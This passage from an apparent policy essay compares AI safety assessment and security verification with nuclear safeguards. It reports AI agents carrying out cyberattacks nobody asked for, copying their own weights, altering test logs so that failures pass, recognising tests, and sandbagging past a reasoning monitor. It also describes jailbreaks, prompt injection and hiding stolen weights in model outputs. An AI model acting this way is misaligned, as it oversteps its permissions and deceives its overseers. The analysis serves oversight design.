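A harder problem is proving whether an attack was instructed. One hidden message is enough to show that it was, but to show that it wasn't, an investigator has to rule out a hidden message in every web page, email and piece of code that the agent read, as well as a backdoor in the model itself. The agencies seem to have anticipated this. National Law Review lists the evidence they want operators to keep, which includes weights, intermediate versions of the model, network logs, reasoning records and actions that the system blocked. Humans should verify the key facts, and models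 from a different family should cross-check them.

Investigators could run the agent again without the suspicious web page. However, ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports from the May workshop that AI systems may produce different outputs under similar conditions, which makes incidents hard to reproduce. Suppose investigators run the agent 20 times with the page and 20 times without it, and it attacks in 12 runs and 4 runs respectively. The page made an attack more likely, but the agent sometimes attacks without it. A safety assessor could learn a great deal about the agent from these hypothetical results, but they would not establish whether the original attack was instructed.

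Some events are mixed even when the facts are clear. An agent might read hidden text telling it to send a file to an outside address, send the file, and then copy its own weights there as well. The hidden text mentioned only the file, so the session contains both an instructed and an uninstructed act. Or an operator might tell an agent to attack a practice network that, through a setup error, leads to real companies. The operator directed an attack, but not on those companies, so it isn't obvious whether the agent's actions were "uninstructed". TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* describes some of Anthropic's tests this year that resemble this case.

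The TechRadar article, by an executive at the security company Mitiga, calls the exclusion of prompt injection and backdoored models a blind spot. This seems overstated, since an attack through prompt injection remains a cybersecurity incident, and other guidance covers those. A stronger criticism comes from an expert at BeyondTrust, in a sponsored article summarised by the Lebanese news site Lebanon24. He argues that the distinction is hard to apply because investigators often don't know the agent's intent when an incident occurs. They do have an identity, a set of permissions and a log of actions, so he would begin by asking whose credentials the agent used. BeyondTrust sells identity security, so he has a commercial interest in this approach, but he is right that these facts are available before the agent's intent is known.

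Much of the agencies' advice does not depend on the cause. They want operators to have shutdown policies for unintended activity, failed controls and monitors that stop working. Operators can follow these policies before anyone knows whether there was an attacker. WENRA similarly advises nuclear plants to stay "cause agnostic" at first. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), written for the research institute RAND, defines loss of control as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Emergency planners may prefer this definition because it does not rule out cases that an attacker started.

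The cause of an incident matters more when operators report it. They must report cybersecurity incidents to CISA where the law requires it, and the agencies ask them to volunteer information about control incidents to specialist centres at NIST and the NSA. An operator who misidentifies the cause may send the report to the wrong place.

### Expertise, accountability and the adversary nobody sent

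The best argument for a line between AI safety and AI security is that they need people with different skills. Security work, such as keeping spies out of a data centre, requires knowledge of cryptography, access control and how attackers behave. Safety work, such as finding out why training has produced a model that deceives its testers, requires skill in machine learning, which a good network defender may not have. Lin and colleagues add that a clear distinction would help funders decide what to fund and help lawmakers write rules for each risk, such as pre-release testing for safety and cybersecurity standards for security.

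A line between safety and security can also make it clearer who is accountable for an incident. If a person directed an attack, the police or a foreign ministry can pursue that person. If no one directed it, attention turns to the developer who built and ran the system. Separate mandates would also make it harder for a developer to excuse poor safety testing by pointing to its strong security.

However, accountability gives people a reason to dispute the cause of an incident. A developer sued over an uninstructed attack would much prefer to discover a hacker's hidden message. An intelligence service that had stolen a model would be happy for investigators to conclude that the model had copied itself. The National Law Review article, written by lawyers, predicts that the new definitions will shape contracts, insurance questionnaires and litigation, so these incentives are probably real. They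 are stronger because the developer usually holds the logs.

Scholars can want AI safety and security managed together without rejecting the distinction between them. According to Lin and colleagues, *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) argues that the two fields developed somewhat separately and lack agreed definitions. The paper cites aviation and nuclear power, where people often distinguish safety from security, as a reason for AI risk managers to address both sets of objectives. But it also observes that an attacker can defeat the filters on which safety depends. Its argument supports pursuing two objectives within one management system, much as the IAEA's expert panel wanted a single management structure at each nuclear site. It doesn't settle whether outside oversight should come from one body or two.

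The most serious argument against a line is that an AI system can behave like an adversary without any person directing it to. In Lin and colleagues' example, Eve can recalculate a checksum to hide a change to the data, which random noise can't do. A capable agent can do this too. If training has rewarded an agent for passing a test, and the agent has access to the log that records the results, it may alter the log so that a failure looks like a pass. A check that was adequate for ordinary software errors is then worthless. By the intent rule this is a safety problem, because no person intended it, but the remedy is a security measure, which is to keep the log where the agent can't write to it.

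The October guidance contains many such remedies. The agencies advise operators to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", to keep agents away from monitoring logs, and to treat an agent's outputs as possible attacks on the software that monitors it. These are ordinary security practices, applied to incidents that by definition have no human attacker. The argument from expertise therefore does not favour giving the safety body sole charge of the attack that nobody requested or the self-copying, because security engineers are needed to contain the agent and machine-learning researchers to explain its behaviour.

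A defender of the line could reply that a model works against its overseers only after its training has gone wrong. Safety specialists would be responsible for training, and security specialists for containment if training failed. This is a reasonable way to organise a laboratory, but it divides the work by stage rather than by incident, so a serious incident would still involve both groups. They would also have to coordinate closely. The agencies warn that a careless recovery from an incident during training could reinforce the behaviour that caused it or make later misbehaviour harder to detect.

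None of the three rules passes the first test as stated, because none assigns every case to one function in a way that both bodies could apply when they need to. The October definition handles uninstructed acts better than they do, but a body using it to decide whether it had jurisdiction might have to finish the investigation first.

The mandates may still be separable in the weaker way that works for plutonium, where each body asks a different question about the same event. A verifier could ask whether any copy of the weights, or any access to the model, is outside the agreed limits. A safety assessor could ask why the system acted as it did and whether it would do so again. The verifier would record a copy on an outside machine as unauthorised without waiting for anyone to establish whether a thief, a careless employee or the model itself put it there. Misuse would require an explicit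 decision about which uses the agreement forbids. The attack that the model carried out unasked would go mainly to the assessor. But if the agreement also limited what a developer may let its agents do to other people's systems, the verifier would have to judge the model's behaviour as well.

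## Evidence from model evaluations: which findings both functions need

An agreement about who may hold dangerous AI models has to specify which models it covers. Nuclear inspectors have a list of materials to check, but AI has no equivalent, so the best substitute is the result of a dangerous-capability evaluation. A safety assessor also needs that result to decide whether a developer may release a model. It is less clear how much of the other evidence about a model the safety assessor and the security verifier would have to share.

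### How an evaluation runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body formerly known as the AI Safety Institute, has tested models' cyber skills since 2023. Many of its tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve hidden data. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that these challenges are too simple and unrealistic for advanced systems, partly because they poorly represent the monitoring a real defender would do. AISI therefore also builds ranges, simulated networks where a model must carry out a whole attack.

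One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network with four sections and about 20 machines, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. The attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. The testers connect the model to software that lets it type commands and read the results. They give it a goal and, for this range, a budget of up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). They repeat the run because a model that succeeds once may fail the next time.

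The score is the share of runs in which the model finishes, or the average number of steps it completes. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026. The model completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later saved version of the same model finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

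Ten attempts is a small sample, so luck could explain the improvement on this range. A standard 95% interval for the true success rate runs from about 11% to 60% after 3 successes in 10, which overlaps with the interval of about 31% to 83% after 6. But the newer checkpoint also finished AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had finished that range before.

A thief would care less about the exact success rate because he could try again. If each attempt independently succeeds 30% of the time, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. In a real company, the first failure might alert security staff and prevent a second attempt. The Last Ones has no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had gained access.

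According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI then spent five months building a harder range, "Zero Energy", and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route in. On 1 December 2026 AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved it. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs that were not cut short by a technical fault, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168.

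In the tests behind those scores, a set-up error let the models start further inside the network than AISI had intended. The range ran automated protection, but no security team was watching it, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the results did not prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports. However, AISI thinks a larger budget or a human guiding the model could produce better results, and it did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

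An inspector who received only "solved, 12 of 12" would know none of this. Even a correct count can mislead, because models sometimes cheat. AISI found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, according to its summary of a July 2026 post, so somebody has to read the transcripts to see how a model got its score. If that isn't the inspector, the inspector has to rely on the reader's judgement.

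He would also need to know which version the testers used, because a register that listed Mythos Preview as a single item would have covered at least two sets of weights that had different results on the same ranges.

### Why testers switch the filters off

AI developers protect their models from misuse by training them to refuse dangerous requests and by running separate programs, called classifiers, that monitor the conversation and block dangerous answers. The trained refusals are part of the model's weights, while the classifiers run on the developer's servers. A thief who copied only the weights would therefore not have the classifiers, and could try to remove the refusals with further training.

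AISI switches off the developer's cyber classifiers to measure what a model can do. OpenAI describes the purpose as measuring "underlying capability", and AISI adds that the conditions should reflect what a capable human attacker could do. For the same reason, AISI gave models live internet access in some runs, which led to one of the incidents of 2026. Results from tests without the classifiers help the safety assessor measure how much harm the filters have to prevent, and they are also the best available description of what someone who stole the model would have.

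The filters can greatly affect test results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which Astra had to show that a software flaw could be exploited. Astra completed 2.4% of these tasks under standard access and 92% under Daybreak Blue, an OpenAI programme that gives vetted security workers more permissive access. An inspector who saw only the first figure would badly underestimate what someone who stole the model could do with it.

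Trained refusals are harder to remove from a measurement because there is no separate program to switch off. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. Astra scored 63% on an ordinary count, below OpenAI's rough threshold of 80%. But it refused many of the questions, and counting every refusal as correct raises the score to 90%, which OpenAI uses as a cautious upper bound. The test therefore doesn't establish which side of the threshold Astra is on. Testing a version without the refusal training would give a better estimate, but that version would be more dangerous to store.

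Testing the filters is a separate job, in which testers look for jailbreaks, ways of wording a request so that the model and its classifiers let it through. According to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, AISI reported in December 2025 that it had found a way past the protections of every system it had tested. It also reported that finding a universal jailbreak, one that works for many forbidden requests, now took several hours instead of minutes. For Astra, OpenAI hired four private firms and showed them which layer of protection had blocked each attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity.

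An inspector concerned only with theft can do without these results, because the classifiers don't protect a stolen copy.

### One capability, three risks

A simple model shows where each kind of finding matters:

theft risk = chance of theft × harm the capability allows

misuse risk = chance the filters fail × the same harm

accident risk = chance of a harmful unrequested act × harm the model's access allows

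Capability also affects the accident risk, because a model with access to a company's computers can do only as much damage as its skills allow.

The following numbers are invented. In one year, the chance of theft is 2%, the chance that the filters fail is 5%, and the chance of a harmful unrequested act is 10%. The capability allows 1,000 units of harm, but in an accident the model's limited access reduces this to 200. The developer then trains a new version that can do twice as much harm in every setting. The table shows how the risks change and what the developer gains by halving one of the three chances.

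| Situation | Theft risk | Misuse risk | Accident risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 20 | 50 | 20 | 90 |
| New version, twice the harm | 40 | 100 | 40 | 180 |
| New version, chance of theft halved | 20 | 100 | 40 | 160 |
| New version, chance of filter failure halved | 40 | 50 | 40 | 130 |
| New version, chance of unrequested act halved | 40 | 100 | 20 | 160 |

The increase in capability doubles all three risks, so everyone responsible for any of them needs to know about it. Each of the other improvements reduces only one risk. A body that audits data centres for the chance of theft and a body that tests filters could therefore work without sharing the data centre's floor plan or the filters' failure rate.

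The real quantities are more complicated. A more capable model may also be better at getting around its restrictions, so capability may raise both the chance of an accident and the harm it would cause. A model that copies its own weights to an outside machine connects the first risk with the third. The harm from theft and misuse would also differ somewhat, because a thief could run many copies unmonitored, while a customer has to use the developer's servers.

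The harm from theft also depends on what the thief could get elsewhere. AISI found that two leading open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap persists, the extra harm from a stolen model would shrink within months. But AISI cautions that the finding does not predict whether open-weight models will match the larger advances in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

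Some sceptics of the cyber danger note that GPT-5.5 equalled Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and that its launch caused no catastrophe, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*. This is a good reason not to treat test scores as forecasts, but it is better evidence about misuse than about theft. Customers use GPT-5.5 behind OpenAI's filters, which may have prevented harm, whereas a thief would have the model without them.

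### What models do without being asked

To measure propensity, testers give a model a legitimate task and record what else it does. In September 2026, AISI published such a test of GPT-6 Astra, using difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulation with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its target through software the target relies on. Nobody had asked for the attack, and the software was outside the task's scope. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

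The behaviour depends heavily on how the testers word the task. OpenAI's system card gives AISI's earlier figures for Astra, which may be based on a different version of the test or a different way of counting. Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not specify whether the internet was in bounds, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly.

OpenAI's own test ranked the two models in the opposite order. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes "honeypots", tempting targets that OpenAI placed around very hard tasks to see whether a model would attack them instead of doing its work. GPT-5.6 Sol went after them in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI designed the honeypots after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Both OpenAI's and AISI's results could be correct if Astra has learned to resist this kind of temptation but not the kind AISI used.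 Help Net Security quotes AISI's view that finding failures unlike those of earlier models remains "an urgent and open technical question".

A model may also realise it is in a test. In AISI's simulation, other language models made up the replies that Astra received from its tools, and Astra sometimes noticed mistakes in them. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes the targets are fake, the result is much weaker evidence about what it would do in the real world. But models from other companies have wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting out of bounds, so a model that attacks only targets it believes are fake may still attack real ones. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it was allowed to reason. Apollo therefore did not regard low rates of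 misbehaviour as substantial evidence that Astra was well behaved.

These findings matter mainly to the safety assessor, since a thief may retrain the model, but the inspector can't ignore them completely. A model's tendency to get round access controls affects the chance that its weights are exfiltrated, which is the inspector's concern.

The inspector also needs some assurance that the model did not deliberately underperform, or "sandbag", in the capability test. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate failures. On a set of programming tasks, the monitor caught none. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably.

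Astra was following instructions in these tests, so they do not show that it hides its abilities by choice, but they do show that a model could hide them and that evaluators might not notice. The inspector would then have a score that was too low and might leave a dangerous model poorly guarded. Nuclear inspectors have to worry about dishonest operators and faulty instruments, but not about plutonium behaving differently when they measure it.

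### One threshold, two sets of duties

OpenAI already uses a single capability finding to decide both how it releases a model and how it guards the weights. Under the Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cyber capability if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra was the first model it had placed at this level.

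Some of the measures that followed applied to customers. OpenAI at first limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers and set the model to refuse more requests from accounts it considers risky. To protect the weights and the machines that hold them, OpenAI also encrypted Astra's checkpoints, tightened access to them and isolated its research networks more strictly. The framework requires safeguards even when a model is used only inside the company, so the designation affected Astra before any customer had it.

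OpenAI explains the measures by describing two ways the same capability could cause serious harm. A malicious person could use the model, or the model could act without authorisation. Some of the protections, such as encrypted checkpoints and restricted networks, work against both a spy and a misbehaving model. OpenAI has good reason to plan these protections together, since the same engineers will often have to build them.

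Once a capability test shows that a model has crossed the threshold, one outside auditor can examine the encryption and another can examine the model's refusals, without either repeating the test. Governments could write an agreement in which that single finding places duties on the developer under separate security and safety regimes.

It is difficult to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold, and the evidence on Astra was mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes how the security company tested the model against current software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, according to OpenAI's system card. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest group. When OpenAI's own experts supervised the model without offering any ideas,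 however, it produced working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

OpenAI was probably right to be cautious, but an assessor who had only Irregular's results could reasonably have decided otherwise. Words such as "many" and "hardened" leave room for judgement that the nuclear figure of 8 kg of plutonium doesn't. OpenAI currently decides for itself whether a model meets the threshold. If the two bodies applied it independently, one might require the developer to guard the weights as Critical while the other approved the model for general release at a lower level. To avoid this, one of them would have to make the finding for both, or they would have to make it jointly.

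### Which findings could stay with one body

The overlap is therefore real but partial, and a defender of separate bodies could divide the findings like this:

| Finding | What the security verifier needs | What the safety assessor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Capability with filters off | Whether the model crossed the threshold, and which version the testers used | Scores, set-up and transcripts |
| Strength of the filters | Nothing, unless the agreement forbids particular uses | Full results |
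| Propensity | Whether the model tries to get round access controls, and whether it may have hidden its abilities | Full results |
| Protection of the weights | Full audit of sites and networks | Whether the audit found a serious weakness or a theft |

Under this arrangement, the safety body would run nearly all the tests of the model, and the security body would inspect buildings, networks and staff access. They would mostly exchange short conclusions. The security body would not need a transcript showing how a model had broken into a network, and the safety body would not need a list of a data centre's weak points. This would satisfy the same weaker condition as nuclear practice, that each body can reach its verdict without the other's full analysis.

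However, this arrangement makes the security body dependent on the safety body. A nuclear inspector can measure his own sample of plutonium, but an AI inspector who is told only that a model is below the threshold cannot tell whether the testers set too small a budget or overlooked sandbagging. He could ask to repeat some of the tests, but even if technical methods let him run them confidentially, he would need the testers' skills and much of their evidence. This dependence would last as long as the developer kept training. AISI's results for Mythos Preview changed between April and May, so a year-old conclusion might describe a model that no longer exists.

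An experiment could help show how much this matters. Researchers could take the records of 20 already-evaluated models, including some close to a threshold, and introduce known problems into a few of the files, such as a model that testers had told to underperform, a badly configured range, or a later checkpoint labeled as an earlier one. One team of inspectors would receive only the short conclusions and the site audits, and a second team would receive everything. Each team would decide how strongly the developer should guard each model. A similar trial could give safety assessors the test records with and without the full site audits.

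If the two teams of inspectors made the same decisions, and the better-informed team caught the planted problems, the short conclusions would probably be enough. If the less-informed team missed problems that the other team caught, the pattern of its mistakes would show what else inspectors need. If they needed the transcripts, the case for separate evidence would be much weaker.

Twenty models would be enough to reveal a large difference but not to rule out a small one. Even if the teams agreed every time, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. For models that can break into a hardened network, one wrong decision in seven would be far too many, so governments would need a larger trial before relying on the result.

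## Evidence from compute and network records

A security verifier who relies on capability tests depends on whoever ran them. To work independently, the verifier would need a commitment that can be checked by counting something, as nuclear inspectors do with plutonium. AI chips are the closest candidate for something to count.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, compares chips with the other things an AI developer needs. Training data and algorithms take up so little space that an inspector is unlikely to find hidden copies. Electricity is easier to measure, but it has many other uses. High-end AI chips are fairly specialised, and training a leading model takes thousands of them, usually in large buildings.

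### How large was the run?

Suppose a developer's records show that 10,000 chips worked together for 90 days. Each chip can perform up to 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they reach 40% of their top speed. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, which gives:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations

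The 40% is an assumption, but the answer doesn't depend heavily on it. At 30% the total would be 2.3 × 10²⁵, and at 50% it would be 3.9 × 10²⁵.

Whether this run would break an international agreement depends on the agreement's terms. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. Four of them forbid training above a set number of operations, which is 10²⁴ in one proposal, 10²⁵ in another and 10²⁷ in the other two. The example cluster would reach 10²⁴ operations in about three days and 10²⁵ in 29 days, but would need almost eight years to reach 10²⁷.

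An inspector could work all this out without examining the model itself. The chips did enough work for a large training run, and if network records show them exchanging data throughout, they were probably working on a single job. But the number of operations doesn't establish what the developer trained, because the same number could produce a chatbot or a weather model. At $2 per chip-hour, a price Baker and colleagues use in one of their estimates, the run would cost about $43 million. An inspector might doubt that a developer would spend that much on a weather model, but that doubt would only be a reason to ask questions.

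The figure also doesn't show whether the model is dangerous. Two chatbots trained with the same number of operations can differ in their ability to attack a network, because their developers used different data and methods. Very little extra computation can also change a model considerably. The proposal with the lowest training limit also forbids more than 10²³ operations of post-training, the further training that adapts a finished model. The example cluster could do that much in seven hours, or 0.3% of the 90 days, and an inspector who can only estimate the chips' utilisation to within ten percentage points would not notice.

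### Finding the chips

The estimate covers only chips that the inspector knows about. Koopmanschap and Barten draw on counts by Epoch AI, which put the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million. Epoch traced 15.7 million to their owners, but identified the buildings for only 15%. Epoch looked only for large sites, so an inspectorate with legal powers could do better. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for, which is about 5% of the total and enough for a hundred clusters like the one in the example.

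Satellites can help find large sites. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or big chiller plants, which look out of place on a building of its size. A data centre with 1,000 chips can use the sort of cooling units found on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 chips fit into a 12-metre container. In one test, an automated classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in satellite images and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their 10,000-chip detection limit rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better. They also think a state that deliberately hid a site might conceal 10,000 chips or even 100,000.

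A site with 1,000 chips is probably too small for a satellite to pick out. It could reach 10²⁴ operations in 29 days, but would need almost 80 years to reach 10²⁷. A government that wants a low compute limit therefore also needs a way to find small sites, and nobody has shown that one exists.

New chips should be easier to track than old ones, because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could register each chip at the factory and later check that it is where its owner says it is.

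Timing a chip's replies to trusted servers at known locations can help check where the chip is. If a reply arrives within 5 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 750 km from the server, because the signal can't travel faster than light. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates this method high, along with on-site inspection. It gives lower ratings to methods for checking what a buyer does with the chips. Audits of the computing capacity that cloud companies provide to customers get a medium rating, and comparing a buyer's declared use with its line of business gets a low one.

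### Nuclear tools applied to AI

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for AI counterparts to 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states' nuclear programmes. One of these tools is the physical inventory listing, in which a state itemises all the nuclear material at a facility. Its AI counterpart would be a confidential report of all the hardware in a data centre, from chips and memory to network equipment and cooling systems.

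Krawec considers the hardware inventory conceptually sound but rates its feasibility low. Her ratings account for politics, institutions and timing as well as technical difficulty, and no international body has the power to demand an inventory. The low rating therefore shows how far governments are from having an inspectorate that could receive one, and is poor evidence that chips are hard to count.

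Krawec gives a high rating to open-source monitoring, which needs nobody's permission. The IAEA runs a database that gathers news, scientific articles, company announcements and social media posts twice a day and tags them by country and facility. Analysts then confirm or discard each entry. An independent research group could build a public version for AI, adding patents and shipping data on chips. It might reveal that a company was building an undeclared data centre, but a lack of evidence would not prove that no such centre was being built, and Krawec accepts that coverage would be incomplete. The most feasible tool for AI therefore has a supporting role in nuclear verification, where the IAEA uses open sources to corroborate what states declare and what inspectors find.

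Voluntary reporting by developers has a medium rating. Krawec suggests that developers could publish summaries of their computing use, red-teaming results (from attacking their own systems to find weaknesses) and incident reports. The computing summaries would interest mainly security verifiers, but the red-teaming results and incident reports would interest safety assessors as well, so both functions would draw on the same voluntary disclosures. The hardware inventory, by contrast, is hard to obtain but does not describe a model's behaviour.

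### Six layers of verification

Counting chips does not show how their owner used them. Baker and colleagues divide the verification problem into four checks: that the developer used its chips as declared, that the declared models, data and code have the properties the rules require, that the known chips ran no other large jobs, and that there are no large hidden clusters. A developer that wants to cheat will exploit the weakest check, so strong results on the other three are of limited use.

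They then describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four checks.

Security features built into AI chips would offer the most detailed evidence. The chips would keep signed records of what they ran, and the verifier could analyse these records confidentially. Some of these features are already common, but they have a poor security record. Individual researchers on small budgets have broken leading companies' hardware protections. Hardware flaws usually can't be repaired after manufacture, and replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, according to the RAND paper's calculation.

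Network taps are separate devices that copy a sample of the data passing between chips or servers. An analyst compares the sample with the traffic that the declared job should produce. Inspectors could fit some versions to existing data centres, but the strongest versions need access to links so close to the chips that manufacturers would have to redesign the equipment. The verifier also needs either unencrypted data or the key to decrypt it. Since the RAND paper, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) has proposed a gateway device that both sides could trust, though the design is still schematic. The device would supply raw evidence of how a developer used its chips. Judging compliance would be a later step, and somebody else would have to search for hidden chips.

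Analog sensors would measure power use, temperature and the like. If the chips used more power than the declared job required, they may have been doing something else. Trusted computers would rerun random parts of the job to check the developer's account of it. The weakness of this approach is its limited precision. If the sensors could account for the example run only to within 5%, a hypothetical figure, the uncertainty would be about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is more than the strictest proposal allows for an entire training run. The sensors, the analysis and the trusted computers all need further development.

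Whistleblower programmes are much closer to being ready. Employees could contact the verifier confidentially and might be rewarded for reporting a violation. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to its first Gemini models, so a large secret project would involve many people who might talk. But a government could restrict the secret work to a small, loyal group, and as AI takes over more of the engineering, fewer people will need to know.

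Interviews with staff are also simple, and inspectors in other fields have long used them. They may expose contradictions even when nobody wants to confess. How well they work depends on how well the staff can lie. Baker and colleagues advise against developing better lie detectors because governments could abuse them.

National intelligence agencies, the last layer, can look for violations without the suspected state's cooperation. But other countries can't easily check what an agency claims to have found. The UN inspections in Iraq also show that an inspectorate's reputation may suffer when it becomes entangled with an intelligence service.

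The RAND paper, which has not been peer-reviewed, finds that the three layers based on staff and intelligence could provide some assurance with little preparation, but that a cheater could probably evade the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. This makes security verification harder to separate from safety assessment, because the layers that are ready soonest are also the hardest to limit to security. An engineer asked about an undeclared training run may know that a model deceived its testers and want to say so, whereas a power meter can't record such deception. Baker and colleagues would restrict interviews to an agreed set of questions. A verifier who followed that rule would need somewhere to refer engineers with safety complaints.

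### Identifying a model and testing it

Baker and colleagues argue that "much of the verification problem is the same" whatever rule one wants to verify. The verifier has to identify the models, data and code that the developer used, and can then run the desired tests on them.

Security and safety would need the same machinery, which may favour a single body, but the work could still be divided. A security verifier could establish which model a training run produced and which model the developer now offers to customers. A safety assessor could then test the model. This would help with the problem of saved versions, since the assessor needs to know that the developer released the version it tested and not a later one. The verifier could compute a short digital fingerprint of the tested weights and compare it with a fingerprint of the weights in use. Changing even one number in the file changes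 the fingerprint.

The claim is more convincing for identification than for testing. Both sides can check whether two files match, but judging whether a model is safe enough depends on the testers' budget and skill, and on whether the model hid its abilities. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that existing evaluations are limited, and they leave the design of good rules and tests outside their study. They also point out that someone with perfect tests could still miss a hidden model that needed testing. Finding models and testing them are different problems, which is a reason to give them to different specialists.

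Identification is still far more intrusive than nuclear accounting, which can be done without inspecting a secret process. To identify a model, its data and its code, a verifier needs some form of access to the developer's most valuable secrets, so the RAND proposals depend on technology for checking declarations confidentially.

Some rules can be verified without examining any model. To verify a limit on the number of chips a state may own, the verifier needs a declaration of ownership and some assurance that there are no large hidden clusters. The verifier does not need to know how the state uses the chips.

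### Theft that leaves nothing missing

The theft of model weights is the closest AI counterpart to the diversion of plutonium, because in both cases something under control ends up where it should not be. Diversion is the act of the state under inspection, while a weight thief usually comes from outside. More importantly, copying the weights leaves the original in place, so the nuclear formula for material unaccounted for would give zero even after a theft.

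The verifier therefore has to monitor every route out of the data centre continuously. If a camera fails in a plutonium store, inspectors can recount the plutonium. They can't make up for a gap in a data centre's traffic log this way, because copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, and a thief may need no more than a day.

A 2024 RAND study by Sella Nevo and colleagues gave developers a common scale of five security levels for protecting model weights. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) summarises the levels. Level 1 is likely to stop amateurs, and level 2 is likely to stop most opportunistic professionals. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and level 4 should stop most standard operations by the leading cyber powers. Only level 5 might withstand those powers' top-priority operations.

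Developers have since adopted at least one defence that also produces a useful record, a limit on outbound data. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Anthropic restricted outbound traffic to protect the weights of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's own report on the measures also lists a rule that two people must authorise certain actions. Anthropic describes the measures as protection against non-state thieves, which leaves out the foreign intelligence services that an international verifier would worry about most.

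If a limit lets only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can steal more than that over the network, "regardless of their attack vector", as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) puts it. But if a model's weights fill one terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) and the data centre sends its customers 1,000 gigabytes a day, a thief who could use all that traffic would have the weights in a day.

The developer can't cut off all traffic, because customers need answers. Rinberg and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, propose checking the answers for hidden data. In their scenario, a thief has taken over a server and hides pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking text. A chatbot picks each word partly at random, but the randomness comes from a starting number called a seed. A separate, trusted computer with the same model and seed should therefore pick almost exactly the same words. Rounding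 differences between machines produce a few legitimate exceptions, and the thief can hide data only among those.

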